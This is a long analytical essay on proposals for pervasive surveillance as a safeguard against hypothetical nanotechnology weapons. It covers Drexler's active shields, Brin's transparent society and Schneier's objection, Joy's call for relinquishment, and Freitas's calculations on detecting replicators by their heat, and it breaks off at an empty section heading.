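# Pervasive Surveillance as a Proposed Safeguard Against Nanotechnology Weapons

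## Molecular manufacturing and the weapons it might make

Since the 1980s, some writers on technological risk have argued that only very extensive surveillance could stop weapons made by molecular manufacturing, the hypothetical production of objects by machines that position molecules precisely. If such machines became cheap and common, they argue, a small group could make weapons of mass destruction in a spare room, and the police would find out too late unless they had already been watching. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Later writers proposed watching the environment, then laboratories, then people. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument to any technology as destructive and as easy to use.

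The threat is conjectural, since nobody has built such a weapon or the machines that would make one, and scientists have disputed for decades whether those machines are possible. Anyone judging the argument has to weigh this danger of unknown probability against the drawbacks of large-scale surveillance, which are much easier to observe because such surveillance already exists.

### Nanofactories and replicators

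*Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, by the technology writer Posch (2026), describes ordinary chemical synthesis as putting compounds together in conditions where they react and assemble themselves. The chemist chooses the ingredients and the temperature, and random collisions bring the molecules together. Molecular manufacturing, which some writers call atomically precise manufacturing, would instead use mechanosynthesis. A machine would hold a reactive fragment of a molecule, carry it to a chosen spot and press it there until a bond formed.

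A nanofactory would repeat that operation an enormous number of times and join the small parts into larger ones. The most detailed plans came from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The forum essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* traces the group's history. The group's own *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a compact system, possibly small enough to sit on a desktop, that would make large diamond-like products with atomic precision. Its main input would be a simple hydrocarbon such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, with small amounts of other molecules to supply oxygen, nitrogen or silicon. It would also need electricity and cooling.

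A replicator is a machine that can build copies of itself from materials around it. Drexler gave the example of a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds to make a copy. The population would double 36 times in ten hours, turning one machine into 2³⁶, or about 68 billion. The copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, though Drexler noted that the raw materials would run out long before then.

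A nanofactory that could build other nanofactories would multiply in the same way, but it would stay on its bench and stop when somebody cut off its gas supply. A free-living replicator would be much harder to design because it would have to find its own energy and materials outdoors. Drexler's 1992 technical work describes fixed machines and conveyor belts, and in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an advocacy group, argued that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. If one ever existed, someone would probably have built it on purpose.

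### What exists in late 2026

The closest work to mechanosynthesis as Drexler imagined it comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. Its researchers use a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally maps a surface by moving a sharp tip over it and measuring a tiny electric current. In their inverted version, tall molecules standing on a silicon surface serve as the tools, and a flat silicon chip above them is where they build. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, started with a chip whose surface atoms all carried hydrogen and removed the hydrogen at two chosen points. They then removed a protective iodine atom from a tool molecule, lined the tool up with the gap, and brought the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the tool transferred a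 pair of carbon atoms to the chip.

This worked well by the standards of the field. The researchers placed a single pair where they wanted it in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They placed a second pair beside it with 97% success, then lengthened one pair into a four-carbon chain (92%) and then the other (84%). Multiplying these rates gives roughly a 70% chance of completing all four steps in a row to build a structure of eight carbon atoms. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 carbon atoms. They did all of this in a vacuum at four degrees above absolute zero.

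In a companion preprint, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) removed atoms as well as adding them. On bare silicon, the same tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 trials. A redesigned tool, with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of a germanium one, removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. The researchers used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms in sequence. They could also pick up a stray atom left behind by one of their operations, which they call a preliminary form of error correction. They describe the method as a prerequisite for "eventual" manufactured products, which seems fair. The company has filed patents and hopes to commercialise the technique. It treats the underlying data as proprietary, so outsiders who want to check the results have to request the data.

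Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have automated a simpler task by training an AI system to arrange individual molecules. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) covered the work in September. According to Techno-Science's *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule*, the system pushed 37 carbon monoxide molecules into a honeycomb on a copper surface in about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. An operator still has to repair the microscope's tip from time to time. The system slides whole molecules across a flat surface, so it is further from a factory than the Ottawa work, but it removes much of the human labour.

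Useful products of atomic or near-atomic precision exist, but most of them owe little to Drexler's designs. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) surveys DNA origami, in which DNA strands fold themselves into designed shapes such as boxes and gears, and silicon circuits patterned atom by atom with scanning microscopes. It describes scaling up as a huge barrier. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, while Cowie's X contains 18. Even a hundred-step build, at 97% success per step and with no error correction, would come out right only about one time in twenty. Nobody has built a nanofactory or the kind of replicator Drexler described.

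Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist and Nobel laureate, had a long quarrel over whether anyone could build an assembler. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics newsletter, notes that both accepted the need for many reactions, specialised tools and error correction. Smalley's more basic objection was that mechanical positioning could not steer chemical reactions as generally as an assembler would require. Damian Allis, a chemist who co-wrote both Ottawa preprints, writes in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* that the field is beginning to move from concept to practice. He has a stake in the field, but the experiments support him on the narrow point, since a fragment pressed against a chosen site on cold silicon does usually bond there. On the larger question, they have done little to change the 2006 conclusion of a US National Academy of Sciences committee that nobody could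 reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products such systems might eventually reach.

Enthusiasts have been wrong about the pace before. In the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's press release *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), Phoenix described progress towards desktop molecular manufacturing as "advancing rapidly". Shvydun and colleagues complain that such literature dwells on extreme outcomes and has had little effect on what laboratories do. They also record the standard reply that it may be too late to prepare by the time the technology arrives. That is a reason to think about the danger early, but a much weaker reason to build permanent institutions around a machine that may never work.

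### Three feared uses

The weapon that caught the public's imagination was the replicator that eats its surroundings. Drexler wrote in 1986 of artificial bacteria that could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days, and journalists took up his phrase "gray goo". He has since said that he regrets the phrase and considers such an accident extremely unlikely. A deliberate release remains conceivable if such a machine is possible at all. Its weakness as a weapon is that it has to act in the open. To do harm it must multiply, consume material and give off heat (Freitas later tried to calculate how much), so instruments placed around the world might find it. They would have to find it fast, because on Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds per copy, each hour of delay multiplies the number of machines by about twelve.

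A small group might prefer a less indiscriminate weapon. A nanoweapon, meaning any weapon made by molecular manufacturing, need not replicate or be microscopic. It could be a swarm of tiny drones, a device that carries poison to a particular person, or a conventional missile that costs almost nothing. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned in 2006 that the technology would be dual-use and would yield far more powerful weapons and surveillance tools. Before an attack, a weapon of this kind might leave no trace in air or soil, so detection would depend on finding the maker, who would have a machine, a design and a plan.

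States could use the same factories to build arsenals, and several people who have studied the subject think this is most of the danger. Drexler himself has called arms control a far greater issue than runaway replicators. Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder argued that an arms race in these weapons would be less stable than the nuclear one, because more countries could afford to enter it and each could hide its production. A government that could not see what weapons its rivals had might arm as a precaution or strike first. The remedy, if there is one, seems to be treaty verification, with foreign inspectors in factories and military laboratories. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would help little, and the government conducting it might itself be hiding an arsenal.

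### Why controls on materials would do little

Governments have kept nuclear weapons rare partly by controlling the materials needed to make them. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so having a design is not enough to build one. A country needs reactors and reprocessing plants to make plutonium, or enrichment plants to make highly enriched uranium. These facilities are expensive and hard to conceal, so inspectors can concentrate on a small number of sites and account for the material by weight.

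The feedstock of the proposed nanofactory is natural gas, which is already piped into millions of kitchens. Inspectors could not account for it by weight or ration it without disrupting ordinary life. Electricity is just as common. A machine that needed unusual amounts of power and cooling might attract attention, but one that fits on a desk might well go unnoticed.

Controlling the machines looks more promising, but only until a factory can make another factory. The Ottawa experiments use scarce equipment: microscopes that run in ultra-high vacuum near absolute zero, purpose-made silicon chips, and tool molecules that specialists have to synthesise. As long as molecular manufacturing depended on things like these, a licensing authority could keep a list of who had them. But if a factory and each of its copies could make another every month, one stolen machine would become 4,096 in a year.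 If copying took a day, one machine would become about a billion in thirty days. The authority would have to keep hold of every machine from the start, because a single loss could undo the whole system.

The scarce inputs would then be the designs and the skill to use them, and designs are easier to copy than factories. Manufacturers could build locks into nanofactories to prevent them from making weapons or unlocked copies of themselves. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, has recommended built-in controls. These would stop a casual user, but a group capable of building its own factory from published science would leave them out.

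### Punishing afterwards and intercepting beforehand

Most law enforcement relies on deterrence. The police investigate after a crime, and the courts punish the culprit, which discourages others. In the simplest model, a would-be attacker holds back when the chance of capture multiplied by the severity of the punishment outweighs the hoped-for gain. States deter one another in a similar way, since a government has cities and an army to lose. Deterrence can work even if the police do not know what everyone is doing, provided that they catch enough offenders later.

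The threat of punishment does not deter an attacker who is willing to die or who wants everyone to die, so better detectives and harsher sentences don't help. Deterrence also assumes that courts will survive the attack and that investigators can trace the weapon to its maker, which may be hard if the maker used household gas and an unregistered machine. The only defense against an attacker who can't be deterred is to intercept the attack before it happens.

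Prevention demands much more of the watchers than deterrence does. A police force that solves 60% of burglaries may deter many burglars, but a force that intercepts 99% of attempts at mass destruction could still fail. If there were a hundred independent attempts, the chance that at least one got through would be about 63%. The watchers also need evidence before any crime has taken place, so they must look at people who have done nothing, nearly all of whom never will. Much of the debate over liberty in the later literature starts from this requirement.

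How intrusive prevention would be depends on what the authorities watch. Sensors that sample air, soil and water for replicators collect almost no information about people, so a society could install many of them with little loss of privacy. But they can detect a release only after it has happened, so they are useful only alongside a way to destroy what they find, such as Drexler's proposed "active shield", an automatic defence against hostile nanomachines. They would also miss any weapon that does not spread.

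Inspectors who monitor equipment and laboratories act earlier. They might license nanofactories, visit research sites, and track who buys the specialised parts. The burden falls on firms, universities and armies, which already tolerate inspections of dangerous pathogens and nuclear material. Such a system is best suited to controlling state arsenals, but it could also restrain small groups as long as they had to get their machines from a known supplier.

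Watching people means following what individuals read, buy, write and say, where they go, and in the extreme case what they do with their hands at home. Its proposed purpose is preventive policing, or monitoring people closely enough to stop a prohibited act before it happens. It restricts liberty more than any other kind of surveillance and gives the most power to whoever runs it. It is also the only kind that could detect someone who already has an unregistered nanofactory, runs it on kitchen gas and lets nothing out of the house until the day of the attack. The case for surveillance of whole populations depends mostly on how seriously one takes that threat.

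## 1986 to 1998: Automatic defences and the transparent society

Drexler considered surveillance of whole populations as a defence against these weapons and rejected it. In *Engines Of Creation* he wrote that only "universal policing on a totalitarian scale" could indefinitely prevent people from developing molecular manufacturing on their own. He thought such policing would be about as dangerous as what it was meant to prevent if anything like a modern government did it, and he doubted that anyone could keep it up for ever. He wanted machines to guard against other machines instead. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later technical survey, his book was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular replicators, although writers had worried about self-copying machines since the 1910s.

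### Why Drexler expected hostile replicators

Drexler did not think the danger would come from the first replicators. He thought engineers in the "leading force", his term for the country or alliance that built them, could make them harmless without much trouble. They could give each machine spare copies of its instructions to keep errors from building up, and set it to stop working after a while. He thought the machines were unlikely to evolve, because a random error usually makes a computer program fail, and the same would be true of a machine run by a tiny computer.

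Theft and deliberate misuse worried him more, since intelligent opponents would look for ways round every precaution. Other countries would also catch up with the leader eventually. He proposed to delay this by removing people's reasons for wanting a dangerous machine. The public would get "limited assemblers", which could make houses, cars or toothbrushes but could not be reprogrammed without special tools. They could copy themselves only a fixed number of times, or not at all.

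Scientists and hobbyists who needed more freedom would get a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, which plugged into a home computer. The user would move a simulated arm on the screen, and a real arm inside the laboratory would move molecules in a work space no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a small demolition charge would surround that space. If anybody pierced a sensor layer, the charge would destroy the contents at close to the temperature of the Sun's surface. Drexler thought even a child could safely build a voracious replicator in there, because only information could leave the laboratory.

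This scheme is attractive because all the watching happens inside the device, so nobody has to know who owns it or what they are doing with it. But the laboratory lets designs out, so somebody could perfect a weapon inside and then build it with a stolen or home-made assembler. Drexler also suggested destroying the records of how the first assemblers were made. He admitted that all these measures would only gain time, because he thought the human urge for power would produce independent efforts, some of which would succeed.

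Drexler considered ways to stop the research altogether and found none that would work. A ban in one country, or in all the democracies, would give the lead to a more repressive state. A worldwide ban would need inspectors who could find microscopic machines. It would also need a line between permitted and forbidden work, but modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, most of them useful to medicine or industry. He asked how anyone could be sure that a hacker in a basement was not close to a breakthrough. To enforce a ban by war, one power would have to occupy nuclear-armed rivals and then keep the whole world under surveillance, and the rest of the world would have to trust it not to use the technology itself.

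### How an active shield would work

Drexler concluded that people would have to live with hostile replicators and defend themselves. He thought fixed walls and flight to distant places were too brittle as defences. The active shield he proposed would work somewhat like white blood cells, using tiny machines to find and fight dangerous replicators of any sort.

Drexler explained the steps most clearly with an example about missiles. A defence system in space would sense that about a thousand missiles had taken off, assess this as a probable first strike, and act by trying to destroy them. It would respond only to massed launches, so its owner could not use it to blockade space, and its builders could make it unable to tell one side's missiles from the other's. No general would give it daily orders. Drexler compared it to a sea or a mountain range, which in earlier wars gave both sides some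 protection without threatening either.

A shield against replicators would go through the same steps with far smaller targets. Drexler left the choice of sensors and weapons to later engineers and conceded that nobody could yet describe the threats or the shields accurately. He suggested that engineers could hold contests inside sealed laboratories, where hackers, biologists and hobbyists would take turns designing attackers and defenders, and then test the most promising shields in Earth-like surroundings in space. If automated design systems worked a million times faster than human engineers, a one-year lead would equal a million years of human engineering.

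Drexler based his confidence mostly on analogies. Cells defend themselves against viruses, bodies against bacteria, and societies against criminals and invaders. In each case, he argued, the defender fights on home ground with stockpiles and allies, and he saw no reason why molecular manufacturing should permanently favour the attacker. The biological examples show that molecular machines can fight other molecular machines, but they are weaker evidence that a shield would be reliable enough. Immune systems often fail, as Drexler himself said, and life goes on because there are other organisms, whereas there is no other biosphere if a shield fails. An immune system may also take days to master a new infection, which is a long time if the invader doubles every 1,000 seconds.

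The shield also depends on the leading force using its temporary advantage to keep others from catching up. Drexler assumed this would happen because he thought the outcome of an open arms race between powers with replicators was hard to predict. The shield would then face only the resources that somebody could gather in secret inside the protected territory. Drexler added that it could act while an enemy was still amassing weapons. But somebody who amasses weapons in secret will probably do it indoors, so the shield would have to search homes and workshops to prevent it. That would make it a surveillance system as well as a defence, and Drexler did not say whether he had this in mind.

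An essay published by Nanotechnology Now (2004) described active shields as "seemingly suicidal", but its author, who also wrote the book *Nano*, admitted that he had at first been unable to think of anything better. Drexler had similarly said in 1986 that nobody had yet suggested a plausible alternative. The lack of alternatives is a fair reason to study shields, but it does not show that one could be built.

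### States with the same machines

Drexler feared governments as well as hackers. He wrote that nuclear weapons can destroy a city but can't occupy territory or rule people, so a disarmed country might still resist an invader. With replicators and advanced AI, however, an aggressive state could conquer or exterminate even a population of armed and dedicated fighters. Later in the book he imagined that totalitarian states whose machines did the work of both labourers and soldiers might discard most of their people.

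He did not expect a balance of power to restrain them. During the Cold War a country could fall several years behind in technology and still keep a rough military balance, but with fast replicators a lag of one day might be fatal. Joint development with the Soviet Union might keep the two sides equal, but either could still win by striking first. He preferred that the democracies stay ahead, avoid threatening anyone's control of their own territory, and build shields that protected everybody.

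That plan gives the leading force more power than anyone has ever had. Drexler's safeguards were those of liberal democracy: the rule of law, free speech, checks and balances, and institutions whose purposes and methods are public. Foreign inspectors could examine the important designs, components and production steps of a shield to see what it would and wouldn't do. Drexler pointed out that democratic governments can already devastate continents and imprison their citizens, and that people live with this because those governments are fairly tame and stable.

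Control of the shield is harder to give up than the missile example suggests, though the argument is reasonable up to a point. Attackers would keep inventing new machines, so somebody would have to keep updating what the shield treats as hostile. The people who wrote the updates would have much of the authority that Drexler wanted to deny to generals. Full openness would also be a problem, because attackers could read the same specifications as inspectors. Drexler asked for institutions "as open as possible, consistent with their mission", which leaves the hardest decisions to whoever defines the mission.

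### Private abuse and government abuse

Drexler returned to the problem in *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book written with Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit. The three authors treat runaway accidents as avoidable. They write that building an omnivorous replicator and trusting a timer to stop it would be like wiring a house with dynamite and trusting the safety catch. They consider deliberate abuse the chief danger, and harder to deal with than accidents.

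They were not much worried about terrorists at first. Nerve gas is fairly easy to make, but by 1991 no terrorist had destroyed a city with it or even made a credible threat to do so. The people who died in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Kurdish parts of Iraq were victims of governments. They reasoned that small groups should not be the main concern as long as molecular manufacturing was harder than making nerve gas. Four years later the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. The attack showed that such groups would try, but it fits the book's observation that governments had done far more damage with these weapons.

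The authors expected the danger from individuals to grow as designs became available. If anyone could build anything, someone, perhaps out of spite, would eventually combine ordinary nanodevices into a dangerous replicator and release it. They thought warning signs would almost surely come first, because causes attract protesters before stone-throwers and produce letter bombs before car bombs. That pattern may hold for political movements, which need members and publicity. It may not hold for a loner with no cause to advertise, which would weaken any case for milder controls that relies on early warnings.

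Their proposed regulation would leave most people alone. Regulators would separate experimental devices from approved products, which anyone could buy cheaply. A researcher in Texas could run experiments by remote control in a sealed laboratory in Maine, which would keep the work confidential while assuring regulators that only information got out. They wanted rules loose enough that honest people would have no reason to break them, because tight rules would encourage underground work. They warned that a campaign to ban the technology would do worse, by driving research out of universities and into secret military programmes, and that a complete ban would eventually have to cover teenagers tinkering in suburban garages.

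*Unbounding the Future* argues that a sensible policy has to balance the risk that private people will abuse the technology against the risk that governments will abuse both the technology and the regulations. The book discusses surveillance only briefly. It notes that cheap manufacturing would make surveillance equipment cheaper and that more surveillance could reduce some dangers, but warns that the watchers "often aren't very well watched". It calls for bounds on surveillance without saying what they should be. It also quotes the entrepreneur James C. Bennett, who wanted controls that would stop the power-hungry without smothering research or creating an overbearing international regime.

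They also assumed that someone would eventually escape regulation and make new weapons. The main purpose of regulation was therefore to gain time to develop protective systems, which they hoped to derive from machines for medicine and environmental repair. They called developing these systems by far the greatest challenge in their book. After five years, the active shield was still the last line of defence, and nobody yet knew how to build one.

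### Brin's two cities

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), David Brin, an American physicist and science-fiction writer, proposed an answer to the question of who should watch the watchers. He started from street cameras, not weapons. The book's first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two cities of the near future, both with little street crime and tiny cameras on every lamp post.

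In the first city, the cameras send pictures to police headquarters, where officers and image-processing software look for offences against public order, or perhaps for unwelcome opinions. In the second, any citizen can view any camera on a wristwatch. A woman walking home late checks that nobody is waiting round the corner, and an anxious parent finds a lost child. An officer arrests a teenage shoplifter very carefully because she knows that strangers are watching. The second city bans cameras from some indoor places but allows them in police headquarters, including the room where the police monitor the city's cameras.

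Brin first argues that surveillance cameras will spread whatever anyone decides. He reports that the English town of King's Lynn installed sixty cameras and saw crime in and near the covered areas fall to a seventieth of its earlier level, that dozens of towns followed, and that Britain soon had more than 300,000 cameras. Comparing crime on the same streets before and after can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes, but the result persuaded other towns. The price of a disguised camera had dropped from $2,500 to $399 by the end of 1997, and military engineers were planning a palm-sized surveillance drone. He thought no law would keep such devices out of the cities for long.

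The second step in Brin's argument is that a law restricting surveillance would mainly stop the people who obey it from watching others. He expected the rich, the powerful and the police to get the equipment anyway, legally or otherwise. In his first city, an ordinary couple may believe official statements that the cameras came down a year or two ago, when the authorities have only replaced them with smaller ones. The couple think they have privacy and can't see their neighbours, but officials can still see everyone.

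Brin then proposed that access should run both ways. He argued that leaders make disastrous mistakes when nobody can criticise them, and that people can't criticise what they can't see. He attributed the success of Western societies to their habit of holding powerful people to account through the press, the courts and laws such as the American Freedom of Information Act. He did not think constitutions were enough. Nearly every new Latin American nation copied the legal checks of the United States in the early nineteenth century, but by his account none of them stayed consistently free. He argued that the United States did better because its people also distrusted authority.

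Brin hoped that much privacy would survive. Homes in the second city are "sacrosanct", and people can object to being watched because they can see who is looking at them. He called the story an oversimplification and listed questions the second city would have to settle, such as whether felons could use the cameras and whether anybody could search a crowd for a particular face.

Brin's argument is strongest about the police and weaker in offering only two cities. A legislature may not be able to stop someone from buying a hidden camera for $399, but it can refuse to fund the staff and contracts needed to connect a whole city's cameras. Courts can also require a warrant before the police look at recordings, or order the police to delete them. Brin's second city also depends on restrictions, since its homes stay private and some rooms have no cameras. If rules can protect a bedroom there, it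 is hard to see why they could never limit what the police record on the street.

### What the book says about weapons of mass destruction

*The Transparent Society* mentions weapons of mass destruction on page 206, where Brin imagined an attack by "nuclear or bio-plague terrorists" and considered how the public would react. He reproduces the passage on his website, in *DAVID BRIN's transparency page*. He was concerned with the political consequences of such an attack. In *From a Scarcity Society to a Gift-based One?* (2011), Brin cited the page as a prediction of the Patriot Act, which extended American surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001, and said that he despised the act. Read that way, the passage warns that a catastrophe would help governments gain new powers. It does not propose universal transparency as a way to catch the terrorists.

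The publisher, Hachette Book Group, advertises the book with the broader claim that reciprocal transparency lets people "detect dangers early", and compares watchful citizens to the T-cells of an immune system. The description is about error and wrongdoing in general, and reading it as a plan for stopping nanoweapons would be a stretch, although the comparison sounds like Drexler's shield with people in place of nanomachines.

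Other people made that connection. In the early 2000s, a contributor to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technologies, wrote in a thread headed *And What if Manhattan IS Nuked?* that there were only a few complete solutions to this kind of terrorism, including a totalitarian state that limited dangerous technology to very few people and a "100% transparent society". In a separate discussion, someone suggested that a transparent society might at least preserve some civil liberties. Another participant objected that it would be safe only if governments could not use what they learned to suppress unpopular opinions. Sandberg, a Swedish researcher in the discussion, added that it would need many of what Brin called "antibodies", people brave and stubborn enough to keep pointing out abuses. Brin himself later wrote about nanotechnology.

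The list members' version would require much more transparency than Brin's second city, which leaves homes unwatched. Somebody with a desktop nanofactory would be working at home, so a hundred per cent transparency would have to include the kitchen and the basement. Brin's assurance that people could keep their most intimate privacy would then no longer hold.

### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

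The best-known criticism of Brin's book came ten years after it appeared. The American security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, a column for *Wired*, that equal access to information does not help much when people have unequal power. He gave the example of a police officer who stops someone and asks for identification. With the name, the officer can search databases, open a police record or put the person on a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification in return, but can do nothing comparable with it.

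Schneier suggested treating a person's existing power as an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose a citizen has an exponent of 1, the police have an exponent of 2, and each side learns ten units of information about the other. The citizen gains 10 and the police gain 10², or 100. If each side learns twenty units instead, the citizen gains 20 and the police gain 400. The gap between them grows from 90 to 380, even though both disclose the same amount. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure power this way, but they show why he thought mutual disclosure could make an imbalance worse.

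He argued that forced openness narrows the gap in power when it applies to governments but widens it when it applies to ordinary people. He therefore wanted cameras pointed at the police and at meetings between lawmakers and lobbyists, and he opposed mass surveillance without a warrant. He gave the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective later denied under oath that he had questioned him. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of the fifteen they had offered before, and they charged the detective with perjury.

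Boing Boing (2008), a technology and culture blog, added the simpler worry that nobody can be sure powerful people are disclosing everything. It had recently come out that the British tax authority ran a special high-security filing system for the very rich, and the blog's writer saw no reason why they would not also get a separate disclosure system.

Brin replied within a week in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*. He accepted that power multiplies the value of information, but said it also multiplies the value of secrets, and asked which was more frightening. He argued that societies had dealt with unequal power before by setting elites against each other, such as regulators against tycoons and unions against managers, and that individually weak citizens could gain power by pooling their influence in campaigning organisations. He noted that Schneier had ended up praising citizens who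 record the authorities, which was much of what Brin wanted.

He also argued against exposing the powerful to scrutiny while shielding everyone else, because somebody has to decide who counts as powerful, and the powerful will probably control that decision and exploit every exception. On privacy, he compared society to a restaurant where diners at open tables mostly leave each other alone, because anyone who leans over to listen gets caught. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, people could listen through them unseen.

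Schneier's argument about power is stronger. A recording has no effect unless someone acts on it. Crespo's helped him because he had a defence lawyer, a court that would admit the evidence and prosecutors willing to charge a detective. Brin's reply relies on much the same institutions when he appeals to regulators, campaigners and judges. He claimed that judges threw out the arrests of people who had recorded the police "every time", but he gave no count. In a country where judges obeyed the government, the citizens of his second city could watch an abuse and be unable to stop it. The restaurant comparison also works best among equals, because a diner can shame another diner for eavesdropping but probably can't shame a secret police force.

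Brin is right that Schneier's rule needs somebody to apply it, and that officials have a strong incentive to classify their own activities as exceptions. The rule still has some use, because a police officer on duty is easy to tell from a passer-by and a law can treat them differently. The difficult cases are secret programmes, which the public doesn't know exist. Reciprocal access would help there only if somebody forced the agencies to grant it, and they resist most when they can cite a threat of mass destruction.

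Two-way access would also let people planning a nanoweapon attack use the cameras, a problem that neither man discussed in the exchange. They could look into any laboratory and copy the chemists' work, and designs may be the last scarce thing they need. Brin had wondered whether citizens of the second city might run search programs that warned them when someone was watching. A person building a weapon could use such a program to detect police surveillance.

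## 2000 to 2006: Watching laboratories and the environment for replicators

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, suggested in *Wired* that scientists might have to give up some research. His article, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, warned that molecular manufacturing, genetic engineering and robotics could make humans an endangered species. Drexler had considered a ban on molecular manufacturing in 1986 and decided that nobody could enforce it. Joy also expected enforcement to be difficult, but he trusted Drexler's active shields even less.

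Joy worried most about self-replication. He told interviewer Casey Walker that once a person can release something that copies itself, the harm can go far beyond the scale of the original act. Whoever released it could be a nation, a company or an individual, and might even have meant well. Joy therefore wanted people to consider stopping work on the most dangerous technologies before anyone could misuse them, which *A Warning from Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems* (Dixon, 2000) called "voluntary relinquishment".

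Joy wrote that checking that the work had stopped would require a system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale. He admitted that it would strain both personal privacy and the commercial secrecy companies depend on, and that people would resist it.

Biological weapons were a discouraging precedent. The 1972 convention banning them provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. *Wait a Nano-Second…*, an article against relinquishment, describes how a new Soviet organisation, Biopreparat, built up huge stocks of smallpox bred for lethality. The United States rejected a draft agreement to add inspections in 2001, partly because it feared they would expose the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies. Inspections for molecular manufacturing would meet the same resistance, and the equipment would be much smaller and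 harder to find.

Some writers still wanted a treaty. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, proposed one for "inner space", modelled on the 1967 treaty on outer space. He also drafted a fallback version that would outlaw all nanoscale research. The Foresight Institute, in a note also titled *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, objected that such a ban would halt nearly all scientific progress if it could be enforced. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, preferred a worldwide regulator that would let the technologies spread safely, though he expected political obstacles to that too.

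### Heat from replicators

Robert Freitas, then a research scientist at the American nanotechnology company Zyvex, answered Joy the same month with calculations. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimated how fast replicators could consume the living world, a process he called ecophagy, and examined whether anyone would notice in time. He concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early warning in every case he examined.

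Replicators would probably consume living things because ordinary rock contains too little usable energy. Freitas estimated the mass of all life on Earth at 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, about 23% of it carbon. Replicators built mostly of carbon could therefore together weigh at most about 23% as much as the biosphere.

He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in 100 seconds. With unlimited food and perfect mixing, the descendants of one replicator could consume everything in about two hours. Wind would take nearly a month to carry them around the world from a single place, but an attacker could cut that to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

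Heat was a more serious limit. To build a diamond-like part, a replicator has to break the chemical bonds in its food and form new ones, and much of the energy escapes as heat. Freitas used Drexler's figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram of finished machine, about five times the chemical energy in a kilogram of wood. The Earth radiates heat into space, and radiates more as it warms. If the replicators worked too fast, the surface would heat up until the water in their food boiled or the food burned.

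An attacker who wanted to keep the Earth below a certain temperature would therefore have to slow them down. Freitas calculated the shortest time in which the population could complete its last doubling:

t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P)

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the duration of the last doubling, in seconds.
- E is the heat released during that doubling, in joules. Freitas multiplied the energy released per kilogram by the mass of the biosphere.
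- R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, so 4πR² is its surface area.
- ε is the emissivity of the surface, or how well it radiates compared with a perfect radiator. He used 0.97.
- σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, which relates temperature to radiated heat.
- T is the highest average surface temperature the attacker will allow, in kelvin.
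- P is the heat the surface already receives from the Sun, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

The denominator is the extra heat the Earth can shed at temperature T. With no replicators, the equation gives an average temperature of 281 K, or 8°C. This is several degrees colder than the real Earth because Freitas left out the greenhouse effect.

In his main example the limit is 300 K, or 27°C. At that temperature the Earth radiates about 2.27 × 10¹⁷ watts, so the replicators can add up to 5.2 × 10¹⁶ watts. A kilogram of machines that releases 100 megajoules as it copies itself every 100 seconds gives off a million watts. The population therefore reaches the limit when it weighs about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of the biomass.

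About seventeen doublings would remain. Since the total heat can't rise, each doubling must take twice as long as the one before. The last takes about 10⁷ seconds, the one before it half as long, and so on, which adds up to about 2 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly seven months. Almost all the warning time comes from these doublings, because the earlier growth could take as little as two or three hours.

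Freitas also considered replicators that worked slowly enough to add only about 4°C, which he thought was near the threshold for immediate detection by climate scientists. He estimated that they would need about 20 months, but that figure covers only the last doubling, whereas the seven months for the faster attack covers the whole heat-limited period. Measured over that whole period, the slower attack would take about three years.

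Even slower replicators might escape thermal monitoring, but they would have to compete with new growth. Freitas estimated that they would need to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace it. He expected people sampling soil and water to find them during the many years this would take.

### The seabed and the air

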